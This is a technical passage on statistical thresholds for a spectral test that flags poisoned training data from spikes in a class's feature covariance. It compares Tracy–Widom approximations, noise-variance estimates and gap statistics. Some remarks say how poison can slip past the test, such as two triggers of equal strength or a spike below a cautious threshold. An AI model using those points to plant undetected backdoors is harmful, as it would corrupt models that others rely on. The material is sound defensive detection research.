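The theorem does not specify the constant C or how large the smaller dimension must be for the bound to apply. The proof also requires that dimension to be even, but the approximation worked as well for odd ones in Ma's simulations. If we assume, for illustration, that C is 1 and that the running example is large enough, the bound at the 5% threshold is 0.0097, so the true rate lies between 4% and 6%. At the 1% threshold, the true rate lies between 0.4% and 1.6%. At the one-in-a-million threshold, where s is 6.26, the bound is 0.0007, or 700 in a million, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 700 times the nominal rate.

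The bound limits the absolute error and falls like exp(−s/2), but the tail falls like exp(−(2/3)s^(3/2)), so the bound grows relative to the tail probability as the threshold increases. Cai and Taljan (2025), in *Microscopic Rates of Convergence for Hermitian Unitary Ensembles*, prove a bound for complex data that falls faster, roughly like exp(−s), and conjecture that the power −2/3 is the best possible. Their bound also limits absolute error, and the complex tail falls like exp(−(4/3)s^(3/2)), so this bound also grows relative to the tail probability.

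The difference between absolute and relative error is more than a weakness in the proofs. For a 2 × 2 noise table X, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX exceeds x with probability

e^(−x) + √(πx/2) · e^(−x/2) · erf(√(x/2)),

where erf is the error function, a standard integral of the bell curve. At the nominal 1% threshold this gives 1.2%, in agreement with Ma's simulation. At the nominal one-in-a-million threshold it gives 37 in a million. In absolute terms the second error is fifty times smaller than the first, but a user of the strict threshold would see 37 times as many false alarms as expected.

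### Computing the finite-size distribution

The 2 × 2 formula is the simplest case of a general one. Chiani (2012), in *Distribution of the largest eigenvalue for real Wishart and Gaussian random matrices*, showed that the probability that the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is at most x equals a known constant times the square root of a matrix's determinant. The matrix has about as many rows as the shorter side of the data table. Its entries combine incomplete gamma functions, and a recursion computes each entry from its neighbour without numerical integration. On a desktop computer, one probability took less than 0.1 seconds for a 50 × 50 table and about 70 seconds for 500 × 500. An older method based on infinite series took hours for 50 × 50.

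The running example also has a shorter side of 500, so its determinant is about the same size. Finding a threshold takes perhaps ten trial values of x, or about twelve minutes at Chiani's speed. If the program carries enough digits to distinguish 0.999999 from 1, the false-alarm rate is exact for Gaussian noise at any α. The running time grows with the cube of the shorter side, so a class with 5,000 features and at least as many examples would take about a thousand times as long.

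Chiani also approximates the Tracy–Widom law itself, for users without special software. A gamma distribution with shape 46.446 and scale 0.186054, shifted down by 9.84801, has nearly the same upper tail as TW1. The relative error in the tail probability is within 0.01% at the 5% point, 2% at the 1% point and 5% at the 0.1% point. At a tail probability of one in a million, the gamma value is about 12% too low. The approximation does not reduce the error from applying the limiting law to finite samples.

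Simulation is the other way to estimate the finite-size distribution, and it does not require drawing full data tables. Ioana Dumitriu and Alan Edelman found a much smaller random matrix that has the same eigenvalues in distribution, with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and just below it. For the running example, it needs 999 random numbers instead of 2.5 million. Even so, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% by direct simulation takes about 100 million draws of this matrix.

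Jiang, Leder and Xu (2014), in *Rare-event Analysis for Extremal Eigenvalues of white Wishart matrices*, reduced this number with importance sampling. They first draw all the eigenvalues except the largest from a noise table with one row and one column fewer. They then draw the largest from an exponential distribution that starts at the threshold or the second-largest eigenvalue, whichever is higher, so every draw contains the rare event. To correct for this, they weight each draw by the ratio of its true probability density to its density under this sampling scheme. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability. With 10,000 draws and a few seconds of computing, they estimated probabilities of a few in a million with a standard error of about 1%, and they estimated probabilities as small as 10⁻⁵⁹. Where direct simulation was feasible, the two methods agreed.

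Their results allow a direct check of the Tracy–Widom tail. The scores below use the constants with n − ½ and p − ½, and the probabilities are per million.

| Size of noise table | Score s | Simulated | Tracy–Widom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 100 | 1.0 | 47,400 | 48,400 |
| 50 × 100 | 3.4 | 915 | 836 |
| 50 × 100 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 × 10,000 | 1.0 | 42,600 | 45,800 |
| 10 × 10,000 | 3.8 | 215 | 310 |
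| 10 × 10,000 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 13 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the Tracy–Widom approximation overestimates tail probabilities, especially far into the tail. This holds for the elongated table, where the threshold produces fewer false alarms than its nominal rate. For the 50 × 100 table, the error changes sign. Near a rate of six in a million, the approximation underestimates the probability by a third, so a detector would raise 50% more false alarms than its user intended.

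The two far-tail Tracy–Widom values in the table come from the tail formula with its next correction terms. RMTstat, the software package that Jiang and colleagues used, gives 2.0 instead of 4.0 for the first value and 11 instead of 13 for the second. A defender who takes a very strict threshold from such a package may therefore add a software error as large as the finite-size error.

### Correction terms

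The change of sign has an explanation, and it makes the error in the running example easy to estimate. Bornemann expands the distribution of the largest eigenvalue as the Tracy–Widom law plus a series of ever smaller corrections, much as the Edgeworth expansion in classical statistics refines the normal approximation to an average. The corrections need no new special functions, only derivatives of F₁ multiplied by polynomials. With the first one included, the probability of a score no greater than s is approximately

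F₁(s) + η · [ (1 − 2τ)s² F₁′(s) − (3 − τ) F₁″(s) ] / 5.

Writing N for n − ½ and P for p − ½, the two parameters are

η = ¼ (1/√N + 1/√P)^(4/3) and τ = 4√(NP) / (√N + √P)².

The parameter η sets the size of the correction and is of order min(n, p)^(−2/3), as we would expect from Ma's theorem. The parameter τ describes the shape of the table. It is 1 for a square table and approaches 0 as the table becomes more elongated.

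The second term in the bracket always makes the upper tail lighter, because F₁″ is negative there. The first term makes the tail lighter when τ is less than ½ and heavier when τ is more than ½. This term grows faster with s, so it determines the sign of the error far from the edge. Setting τ = ½ gives a ratio of the longer side to the shorter of (3 + 2√2)², or about 34. The true far tail is therefore lighter than the Tracy–Widom tail when the ratio is above 34 and heavier when it is below. This matches the simulated tables, whose sides have ratios of 2 and 1,000.

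The size of the first correction is also accurate when the table is not too thin. At 50 × 100 and a score of 5.7, it raises the Tracy–Widom estimate from 4.0 to 5.9 in a million, compared with the simulated 6.0. At 10 × 10,000 it overshoots, lowering the estimate from 13 to about 3 in a million when the simulated value is 6.5. One correction term is not enough in this case because, with a shorter side of 10, η is 0.058, ten times its value in the running example.

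For the running example, η is 0.0057 and τ is 0.73. The sides have a ratio of 10, so the far tail should be slightly heavier than the Tracy–Widom law predicts. The correction changes a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to about 4.98%, 1% to 0.997%, and one in a million to 1.04 in a million. Even at a nominal one in a billion, the true rate is only about 10% higher. Raising the threshold by 0.0001 would restore the exact one-in-a-million rate. The Tracy–Widom threshold is therefore accurate enough at this size for any false-alarm rate a defender is likely to choose, provided the data are white Gaussian noise.

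This conclusion is well supported but not fully proved. Bornemann proves the expansion for complex data, up to a fixed number of terms. For real data, he derives it from two assumptions about the expansion's structure and calls it a conjecture. The evidence for the conjecture includes simulations with a million draws and a separately proved expansion of the average eigenvalue density, which agrees with the conjectured one for at least ten orders. Liu, Mao and Zhang (2026), in *Edgeworth expansions of extreme eigenvalue distributions for random unitary ensembles*, have since proved that the expansion continues to every order for the largest eigenvalue of complex Hermitian noise matrices. For complex covariance matrices they treat the smallest eigenvalue instead, and they do not cover real data.

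The expansion's remainder also has an unspecified constant, so proving the expansion for real data would not by itself certify a strict threshold, but it would come much closer than Ma's bound. After one correction term, the remainder is of order η² · exp(−s). If the constant is 1, this is 0.06 in a million at the one-in-a-million threshold in the running example, compared with 700 in a million from Ma's theorem.

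### A bound that holds at every size

Some users may want a guarantee with no unknown constants and no minimum sample size. Gaussian concentration provides one. It concerns the largest singular value of the noise table X, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. For every n, p and t ≥ 0,

P(largest singular value of X exceeds √n + √p + t) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

The bound combines two facts. The average of the largest singular value is at most √n + √p. Changing the entries of X changes the largest singular value by at most the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and any function of independent standard normal variables with this property exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2).

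The threshold for the covariance matrix is (√n + √p + t)² / n, where t satisfies exp(−t²/2) = α. For α equal to one in a million, t is 5.26, and the threshold is (70.71 + 22.36 + 5.26)² / 5,000 = 1.934. The table compares the two approaches for the running example.

| Nominal rate α | Tracy–Widom threshold | True rate with one correction term | Concentration threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.739 | 4.98% | 1.825 |
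| 1% | 1.747 | 0.997% | 1.847 |
| One in a million | 1.777 | 1.04 in a million | 1.934 |

The concentration thresholds are far too cautious. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the concentration threshold is about 0.20 above the bulk edge, compared with 0.045 for Tracy–Widom. Even the 5% concentration threshold is higher than the one-in-a-million Tracy–Widom threshold. The bound allows the singular value to vary as much as a normal variable with standard deviation 1, but in the running example its actual standard deviation is about 0.25. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for the worst possible function of the noise, and it doesn't use the fact that a maximum over many directions varies less than the value along any one of them.

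Michel Ledoux and Brian Rider proved sharper inequalities for finite tables, according to *Optimal upper tail estimates for the edge eigenvalues of β-ensembles* (2026). Their exponent grows like s^(3/2), as it does for the Tracy–Widom law, but its constant is not the best possible. In *Optimal tail estimates in β-ensembles and applications to last passage percolation*, Baslingker, Basu and colleagues (2024) then proved estimates whose constant matches the Tracy–Widom law, which is 2/3 for the upper tail of real data. These results describe how fast the tail falls as s grows, but not precisely enough to set a threshold. At s = 6.26 the exponent is about 10.4, and a 10% error in it changes the probability by a factor of 2.8.

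The concentration bound's higher threshold misses more poison. The limiting eigenvalue reaches 1.777 at a spike strength of 0.46 and 1.934 at a strength of 0.69. If the poison shifts its examples by a length of 3, as in the running example, these strengths correspond to about 270 and 420 poisoned examples out of 5,000.

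## When the noise level is unknown

The thresholds so far assume that the defender knows the noise variance. For the features of a trained network, the variance is unknown, so the defender has to estimate it, usually from the same examples that may contain poison.

### How much a small error matters

If a defender in the running example estimates the noise variance as 0.99 when it is 1, the largest noise eigenvalue appears 2.4 Tracy–Widom scales too high. A threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of clean classes then gives them on about 55%. Even an underestimate of 0.1% raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 7%. An overestimate of 1% lowers the rate to about 0.1%, but the test misses spikes it would otherwise have caught.

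The test is this sensitive because an error in the variance multiplies the whole eigenvalue, while the score measures only the eigenvalue's small deviation from the centre. A relative error in the variance changes the score by about that error times μ/σ, the centre divided by the scale, which is 239 in the running example. For a fixed ratio of features to examples, μ/σ grows like n^(2/3), so with ten times as many examples and features, an error of 1% would shift the score by about 11. Larger data sets therefore need a more accurate noise estimate, although they also make one easier to obtain.

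### Dividing by the average eigenvalue

The simplest estimate of the noise variance is the average of all the sample eigenvalues, which equals the average sample variance of the features. Dividing the largest eigenvalue by it gives the statistic

U = λ₁ / [(λ₁ + … + λₚ)/p].

Multiplying all the data by a constant changes the numerator and denominator of U by the same factor, so the unknown variance cancels. Theory also supports using U. He and Xu (2017), in *Estimating tail probabilities of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue*, note that U is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio test for a single spike in white noise of unknown variance. That test compares how well the best model with a spike and the best model without one fit the data.

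The average eigenvalue is very precise because it uses all np numbers in the data table. For white noise, its relative standard error is √(2/(np)). In the running example this is 0.09%, or about 0.2 Tracy–Widom scales. The error shrinks like 1/p as the data grow, faster than the fluctuations of λ₁, so U has the same Tracy–Widom limit as λ₁.

The approximation is much worse for U than for λ₁ when there are few features. Nadler (2011), in *On the distribution of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue*, simulated five million real-valued noise tables with 100 examples and 10 features. The actual false-alarm rates were as follows.

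| Nominal rate | λ₁, variance known | U, usual threshold | U, corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.31% | 1.04% |

The usual threshold is too high for U because U varies less than λ₁. When the noise in a sample happens to be strong overall, U's numerator and denominator are both large, and the division removes the variation they share.

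Nadler's correction uses the fact that for Gaussian noise U is independent of the average eigenvalue. Since λ₁ is the product of the two, its score behaves like the score of U plus an independent normal error with standard deviation

δ = √(2/(np)) · μ/σ.

Removing the effect of this error from the Tracy–Widom law gives the approximation

P(score of U exceeds s) ≈ 1 − F₁(s) + ½ δ² F₁″(s).

The second derivative F₁″ is negative in the upper tail, so the correction lowers the false-alarm probability. The correction matters a great deal with 10 features and 100 examples, where δ is 0.78, but much less in the running example, where δ is 0.21. There, a nominal rate of 5% becomes about 4.8%, 1% becomes 0.94%, and one in a million becomes roughly 0.85 in a million. A defender with a class of this size can use the ordinary threshold and accept a slightly conservative test.

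For real-valued data, the correction relies partly on the conjecture that the largest eigenvalue's density and the slope of that density converge to those of the Tracy–Widom law. Nadler proved this only for complex data, and his theorem also needs a smoothness assumption about U. The method of He and Xu, which adapts the importance sampling of Jiang and colleagues to U, needs neither the conjecture nor the smoothness assumption. The level that the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, must exceed now depends on the other eigenvalues. If R is their sum, U exceeds x exactly when λ₁ exceeds xR/(p − x).

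Poison adds variance, which raises the average eigenvalue. A spike of strength h raises it by a fraction h/p, or 0.09% for the poison in the running example. This lowers the score by 0.2 and hardly affects detection, but many spikes together can do real harm. Twenty directions of strength 0.43, whether from several triggers or from natural subgroups, would raise the average by 1.7%. Each direction alone has a limiting eigenvalue about 4 scales above the centre, and the inflated average would reduce that distance to about zero.

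### Estimating the noise from the bulk

A natural response is to leave the suspicious eigenvalues out of the average. Ma does this by repeating the earlier test for the next eigenvalue with a new noise estimate each time. Starting at k = 0, the analyst sets aside k eigenvalues and divides the next one by the mean of the p − k that remain, increasing k by one until an eigenvalue is consistent with noise.

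This estimate has a bias of its own, in the other direction. A spike of strength h adds h to the sum of the population eigenvalues, so the sample eigenvalues of the running example sum to about p + h. But the spike's own sample eigenvalue is near (1 + h)(1 + c/h), which is larger than its population value of 1 + h by c(1 + 1/h). The other eigenvalues have to be smaller by the same total amount. Their mean therefore underestimates the noise variance by about

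c(1 + 1/h) / (p − 1).

If the eigenvalue set aside was noise, the bias is larger because the mean omits the largest of the 500 noise eigenvalues. The two averages have the following errors in the running example.

| Spike present | Average of all eigenvalues | Average without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.14% |
| h = 0.43 | +0.09% | −0.07% |
| h = 5.7 | +1.1% | −0.02% |
| h = 50 | +10% | −0.02% |

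The choice hardly matters for a single weak spike, but a strong spike must be excluded from the average before testing the next eigenvalue. For example, a natural subgroup with h = 5.7 would inflate the full average enough to lower the second eigenvalue's score by 2.7, which could cause the test to miss weak poison.

Setting aside too many eigenvalues also causes false alarms, because it makes the noise estimate too low. Suppose a defender drops the ten largest eigenvalues of a clean class, averages the other 490, and tests the largest eigenvalue against that average. The noise estimate is about 1.4% too low, and a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm on roughly 80% of clean classes. The sequence of tests limits this problem by dropping an eigenvalue only after a test has flagged it.

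Kritchman and Nadler (2008) developed a sequence of tests that accounts for the interaction between signal and noise eigenvalues. The bias formula gives one way to make such an adjustment. Using the current noise estimate as the unit, the analyst sets the sample eigenvalue equal to (1 + h)(1 + c/h), solves for h, and subtracts the population value 1 + h from the total instead of the inflated sample eigenvalue. This changes the noise estimate, so the analyst repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. In *Non-Parametric Detection of the Number of Signals*, Kritchman and Nadler found that their tests outperformed minimum description length, an older rule that chooses the number of signals that gives the shortest encoding of the data.

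To estimate the noise variance without deciding which eigenvalues are spikes, Bykhovskaya and colleagues discard the top and bottom quarters of the eigenvalues, sum the rest, and divide by the sum that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for noise of variance 1. A single spike, however strong, can move each remaining eigenvalue by at most one place in the ranking. In the running example, this changes the estimate by at most about 0.2%, or half a Tracy–Widom scale, while a spike of strength 50 changes the average of all the eigenvalues by 10%.

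They show that the error of this estimate is of order log(p)/p, which becomes negligible compared with the fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue as p grows. At p = 500 the guarantee is weak, because the error could reach 1.2%, or 3 scales, if the unspecified constant were 1. The actual error is probably much smaller, but a defender should check it by simulating noise of the same size before relying on the estimate.

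All these estimates assume that the bulk consists of white noise. If the features have unequal variances, even a perfect estimate of the average variance puts the bulk edge in the wrong place. The estimate from the middle half of the eigenvalues also assumes the shape of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which it uses to convert a partial sum into a variance.

### Onatski's ratio of gaps

The econometrician Alexei Onatski proposed a statistic in 2009 that needs no estimate of the noise. It uses only the gaps between successive eigenvalues:

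R(κ) = the largest value of (λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁) / (λⱼ₊₁ − λⱼ₊₂) for j = 1, …, κ.

Here κ is a whole number the user chooses. Subtracting neighbouring eigenvalues removes the position of the edge, and dividing one gap by the next removes the scale. Under the null hypothesis, the leading eigenvalues have a joint Tracy–Widom limit, so the limiting distribution of R(κ) contains no unknown quantities. The user can find its quantiles by simulating symmetric Gaussian noise matrices. This also works for many bulks with unequal variances, because their behaviour at the edge differs only in position and scale.

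The choice of κ matters because the denominator also contains sample eigenvalues, which may belong to spikes. In the running example, a single spike of strength 1 puts the largest eigenvalue near 2.20 and the next near 1.72, with a noise gap of around 0.01 below that. R(1) is then about 40, far more than noise usually produces. Adding a second spike of strength 2 puts the leading eigenvalues near 3.15, 2.20 and 1.72, which reduces R(1) to about 2. The test with κ = 1 no longer detects a spike, even though the evidence for one is much stronger than before.

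With κ = 2 the ratio would include the large drop from 2.20 to the bulk. A cautious user might therefore choose a large κ, but this raises the threshold, because the maximum of many noise ratios tends to be higher than the maximum of a few, and the test loses power against a single spike. Choosing κ is hard when detecting poison because the defender seldom knows how many natural subgroups a class contains.

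### The scaled gap

Dörnemann and Lopes (2025), in *Tracy-Widom, Gaussian, and Bootstrap*, keep the first gap but estimate its scale directly instead of dividing by the next gap. Their statistic is

T = (λ₁ − λ₂) / (estimated Tracy–Widom scale).

Its null hypothesis is that the largest population eigenvalue lies below the critical threshold. A weak spike satisfies this null, so a test that stays silent gives no evidence that the class is free of poison. The rest of the population eigenvalues need not be equal, and the critical threshold depends on all of them. Write ℓ₁ ≥ … ≥ ℓₚ for the population eigenvalues. The threshold is 1/ξ, where ξ is the number between 0 and 1/ℓ₂ that solves

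(1/p) Σ [ℓⱼξ / (1 − ℓⱼξ)]² = n/p, with the sum running from j = 2 to p.

For white noise of variance 1 this gives the familiar 1 + √c, or 1.316 in the running example.

Near the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue follows neither a Tracy–Widom nor a normal distribution. Dörnemann and Lopes therefore leave a space between the hypotheses, whose width depends on a separation parameter ε chosen by the user:

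- null hypothesis: ℓ₁ ≤ 1/((1 + ε)ξ)
- alternative: ℓ₁ ≥ 1/((1 − ε)ξ)

They use ε = 0.2 in most of their simulations. In the running example, the null then covers spike strengths up to 0.10, and the alternative covers strengths of 0.65 and above. The poison, at 0.43, falls in neither range, so the theorems give no detection rate for it. It falls under the alternative only if ε is below about 0.08.

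The scale estimate takes three steps. The first estimates ξ from the distances between the largest sample eigenvalue and the others:

ξ̂ = (1/n) Σ 1/(λ₁ − λⱼ), summed from j = 2 to n.

When there are fewer features than examples, the missing eigenvalues count as zeros. The second step estimates the population eigenvalues with QuEST, a method by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, and lowers any estimate above 1/((1 + ε)ξ̂) to that value. The cap forces the estimated population to satisfy the null hypothesis. The third step puts these estimates into the formula for the Tracy–Widom scale of a general population,

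scale = n^(−2/3) · (1/ξ) · {1 + (1/n) Σ [ℓⱼξ / (1 − ℓⱼξ)]³}^(1/3), summed over all p eigenvalues.

Dörnemann and Lopes prove that, under the null, the estimate's relative error tends to zero and the false-alarm rate tends to the nominal rate as n and p grow. They assume that each example is a linear transformation of independent variables with light tails, and that p/n does not approach 1. They also prove that the power tends to 1 if the leading eigenvalues are distinct and satisfy the alternative.

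The simulations used 600 examples and 400 features, for which the critical threshold is about 1.82. The table gives the share of data sets in which each test raised an alarm, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and ε = 0.2. The remaining population eigenvalues were all 1.

| Three largest population eigenvalues | Scaled gap T | R(1) | R(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
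| 2.5, 1.5, 1.3 | 96% | 42% | 12% |
| 3.5, 1.5, 1.3 | 100% | 97% | 46% |
| 4, 3, 1 | 100% | 0% | 28% |
| 3, 3, 1 | 73% | 0% | 17% |

The scaled gap had more power than Onatski's ratio even with a single strong spike, where κ = 1 is the ideal choice. With two strong spikes, R(1) failed completely. The scaled gap is weak when two spikes are equally strong (last row), because their sample eigenvalues lie close together and the gap between them can be small even though both are far above the bulk. This would help an attacker who plants two triggers of equal strength, or one whose poison happens to match a natural subgroup in strength.

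The choice of ε had almost no effect on false alarms but a large effect on power. For a single population eigenvalue of 2.5, the test raised an alarm in 96% of data sets at ε = 0.2, in 93% at 0.1 and in only 31% at 0.04. Power falls because a spike inflates the scale used to judge it, and much more so when ε is small. In the scale formula, an estimated eigenvalue at the cap adds 1/(nε³) to the expression in braces. With 600 examples, this is 0.2 at ε = 0.2 and 26 at ε = 0.04, compared with a total of about 2.2 for white noise. With the 5,000 examples of the running example and ε = 0.078, the addition is only 0.4, so a small ε reduces power much less there.

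A user who does not want to fix ε in advance can report the smallest ε at which the test rejects the null. Dörnemann and Lopes suggest treating a value well below n^(−1/3) as solid evidence of an eigenvalue above the threshold. In the running example, n^(−1/3) is 0.058.

The scaled gap applies more generally but is less sensitive here because it doesn't use the location of the edge. The poison in the running example has a limiting eigenvalue of 1.761. With a known noise variance, this is about 4.1 standard deviations above the average for the largest noise eigenvalue. The gap to the next eigenvalue is about 5.3 Tracy–Widom scales. In noise alone, the gap averages 2.0 scales with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the same poison is only about 2.9 standard deviations above average. If the defender has good reason to believe the noise is white, dividing by the average eigenvalue is the better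 choice for a single weak spike.

The method extends to later gaps. The user tests λ₁ − λ₂, then λ₂ − λ₃, and so on, re-estimating the scale each time, and counts the gaps before the first one the test can't distinguish from noise. If there are K distinct eigenvalues above the threshold, the count is exactly K with probability tending to 1 − α. The count was two both for quarterly returns on 440 stocks over 53 quarters and for those on 364 stocks over 93 quarters. The p-values for the first gap were 0.00 to two decimal places, while those for R(10) were 0.11 and 0.12.

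### Simulating from the fitted noise

The capped eigenvalues also make a bootstrap possible, which estimates a statistic's distribution by recomputing the statistic on simulated data sets. The ordinary bootstrap draws examples from the original data with replacement, and it often fails for the largest eigenvalues when no spike is above the critical threshold. Dörnemann and Lopes instead repeatedly draw n Gaussian vectors whose feature variances are the capped eigenvalue estimates, and compute the leading sample eigenvalues each time. They recommend this only if the scaled-gap test has not rejected the null. The method can then approximate the distribution of any continuous function of the leading eigenvalues after suitable centring and scaling, without a new formula for each function.

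In tests with 500 examples and 300 features, the bootstrap's 95% quantile for the first gap covered between 94% and 96% of the true distribution, so a nominal 5% test would have raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases. For the largest eigenvalue, the coverage was 93% to 95% with Gaussian data and 92% to 93% with a heavier-tailed distribution.

The figures for the largest eigenvalue do not show that the bootstrap can set a threshold for λ₁ itself. Dörnemann and Lopes measured λ₁ from the true bulk edge and in units of the true scale, neither of which a defender knows, and they measured each bootstrap eigenvalue from the edge of the fitted population. The comparison therefore tests the shape of the distribution but not the error in locating the edge. That error matters most when the noise level is unknown, since a 0.4% error in the edge is a whole Tracy–Widom scale in the running example.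 The results for the gap are more useful to a defender, because the position of the edge cancels and a 1% error in the scale changes a gap of 4 scales by only 0.04 scales.

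## Clean data that are not independent Gaussian noise

Most of the thresholds so far assume that the examples in a clean class are independent draws of white Gaussian noise. The features of a trained network satisfy this only roughly, and the effect on the test depends on which assumption fails. Moderately non-Gaussian entries move the largest eigenvalue by less than one Tracy–Widom scale. But feature variances that are 10% above or below their average cause the white-noise test to give false alarms on nearly every clean class.

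### Heavy tails and single large entries

The Tracy–Widom law holds for many distributions besides the Gaussian, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. Mathematicians call this edge universality. Early proofs for covariance matrices required symmetric distributions with very light tails. Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, found exactly how heavy the tails can be. Let q be an entry with mean 0 and variance 1, and let all the entries be independent copies of it. The largest eigenvalue has the same limiting law as for Gaussian data if and only if

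s⁴ · P(|q| ≥ s) → 0 as s → ∞.

This condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. If it fails, the probability that the largest eigenvalue exceeds a given level above the edge does not tend to zero, however high the level.

A single huge entry can create an outlier. An entry of size q adds about q²/n to the sample variance of its feature, so it acts like a spike of strength q²/n, which reaches the critical strength √c when q⁴ = np. The table has np entries, so the expected number at least this large is np · P(|q| ≥ s), where s⁴ = np. This is the expression in Ding and Yang's condition, which therefore requires the expected number of such entries to vanish as the data grow.

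In the running example the critical size is about 40 standard deviations. Suppose the entries follow Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, rescaled to variance 1. With four degrees of freedom, the expected number of entries beyond the critical size is about 1.5 in any large table, and the Tracy–Widom law fails. With five degrees of freedom the law holds in the limit, but convergence is slow, and about 8% of clean classes the size of the running example contain an entry large enough to push the largest eigenvalue past the 1% threshold. A defender can check for this problem by comparing the largest standardised entry with the fourth root of np.

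### The fourth-cumulant shift

*Quantitative universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance matrices* (Wang, 2019) proved the first explicit rate of convergence to the Tracy–Widom law for covariance matrices with non-Gaussian entries. The error in the probabilities is at most of order N^(−2/9), apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N, where N is the smaller dimension of the table. *Convergence rate to the Tracy–Widom laws for the largest eigenvalue* (Schnelli and Xu, 2021) improved this bound to nearly N^(−1/3). At N = 500, these powers are 0.25 and 0.13, compared with 0.016 for the rate that Ma proved for Gaussian data. The constants in all three results are unspecified.

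Schnelli and Xu suspect that N^(−1/3) is the best possible rate for general covariance matrices. Landon and Xian (2025) proved the corresponding statement for Wigner matrices, which are symmetric N × N matrices with independent entries on and above the diagonal. In *Edge homogenization of Dyson Brownian motion and applications*, they found large classes of Wigner matrices whose largest eigenvalue differs in distribution from the Gaussian case by at least about N^(−1/3).

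The difference comes from the fourth cumulant, κ, which equals the average of q⁴ minus 3 for an entry q with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for most heavier-tailed distributions, and −2 for a variable that takes the values ±1 with equal probability. Landon and Xian show that a non-zero κ shifts the mean of the largest eigenvalue by order 1/N. Since the eigenvalue fluctuates on a scale of N^(−2/3), the shift is of order N^(−1/3) in Tracy–Widom units. *Convergence rate to the Tracy–Widom laws for the largest eigenvalue* (Schnelli and Xu, 2022), a companion paper on Wigner matrices, had already linked the leading term of its error bound to the fourth cumulant. The third cumulant, which measures asymmetry, contributes negligibly.

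For covariance matrices, a first-order calculation (not a proof) puts the shift at

κ (1 + √c)² / (n√c), or κ (1 + √c)^(2/3) p^(−1/3) in Tracy–Widom units.

In the running example this is 0.15κ units. A nominal 5% test would have a false-alarm rate of about 3% with entries of ±1, and about 9% with entries from the double-exponential distribution, where κ is 3. A defender can estimate κ from the data and move the centre accordingly. Landon and Xian expect that subtracting such a shift would restore fast convergence for Wigner matrices, although the right shift depends on the model.

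The gap between the two largest eigenvalues avoids the problem because the shift moves both of them together. For Wigner matrices with smoothly distributed entries, Landon and Xian prove that the distribution of the gap differs from its Gaussian counterpart by at most about 1/N. They do not prove this for covariance matrices, but if the same cancellation occurs there, the gap statistics of Onatski and of Dörnemann and Lopes have another advantage.

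### Unequal variances and correlated features

If the features have different variances, or are correlated, the population eigenvalues ℓ₁ ≥ … ≥ ℓₚ are no longer all equal. The Marchenko–Pastur edge (1 + √c)² is then wrong even for Gaussian data. The equation that Ding and Yang use to locate the edge amounts to

b = the minimum of 1/ξ + (1/n) Σ ℓⱼ/(1 − ℓⱼξ) over ξ between 0 and 1/ℓ₁.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the equation that Dörnemann and Lopes use for the critical threshold, except that the sum now includes the largest population eigenvalue. The same ξ goes into the scale formula given with their method. For white noise of variance 1, the minimum is (1 + √c)², as expected.

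Suppose half the features in the running example have variance 0.9 and the other half 1.1. The edge moves from 1.732 to 1.780 and the scale from 0.0072 to 0.0078. The 1% threshold for white noise, 1.747, is more than four scales below the new edge, so the test raises a false alarm on over 99% of clean classes. Dividing by the average eigenvalue does not fix this because the average is still about 1. With variances of 0.5 and 1.5, the edge is at 2.280, far above the white-noise threshold.

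A defender can equalize the variances by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, but correlations remain, and they also make the population eigenvalues unequal. Features in the same network layer are usually correlated because many respond to the same visual patterns.

The Tracy–Widom law often still applies with the correct edge and scale. El Karoui's *Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue* proved this for complex Gaussian data with a large class of covariance matrices. Lee and Schnelli's *Tracy-Widom Distribution for the Largest Eigenvalue of Real Sample Covariance Matrices* (2014) proved it for real data, including non-Gaussian entries. The main condition is that ℓ₁ξ stays below 1 by a fixed margin as the data grow, which keeps every population eigenvalue away from the critical threshold 1/ξ. Bao, Pan and Zhou's *Universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance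 matrices with general population* (2013) showed that TW1 remains the limit when a fixed number of spikes lie below the critical strength.

These theorems guarantee little at finite sizes. For a general diagonal covariance, Wang's error bound is of order N^(−1/57), which falls to 0.1 only when N reaches 10⁵⁷. The actual error is surely much smaller, but the evidence for that has to come from simulation. Unless the test uses a gap statistic, the defender also has to estimate the population eigenvalues well enough to locate the edge to within a fraction of the Tracy–Widom scale.

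### Edges without a square root

The condition on ℓ₁ξ can fail even when no population eigenvalue stands apart from the others, if the eigenvalues thin out gradually towards their maximum. The density of sample eigenvalues may then fall to zero more gently than a square root, and the argument for the n^(−2/3) scale no longer works.

Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, analyse densities that vanish like t^(a−1) at a distance t below the edge, with a greater than 2. (The square root is a = 3/2.) The counting argument for the Tracy–Widom scale now puts the largest of N eigenvalues at a distance of order N^(−1/a). For N = 500 and a = 3 this power is 0.13, while the Tracy–Widom power N^(−2/3) is 0.016. The limiting distribution is a Weibull law,

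P(score ≤ x) = exp(−|x|^a) for x ≤ 0,

which also describes the maximum of independent draws from a bounded distribution. It has no tail above the edge, so a threshold at the bare edge would produce almost no false alarms in a large sample. Lee and Schnelli proved the Weibull limit for a Wigner matrix plus a random diagonal matrix, in which the diagonal entries determine the largest eigenvalues.

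Bocchi and colleagues also study covariance matrices in which each example carries a random weight r, with a density that vanishes like (r_max − r)^(a−1) at the maximum weight. For white features, the edge inherits this shape if a > 2 and

p/n > the average of [r/(r_max − r)]².

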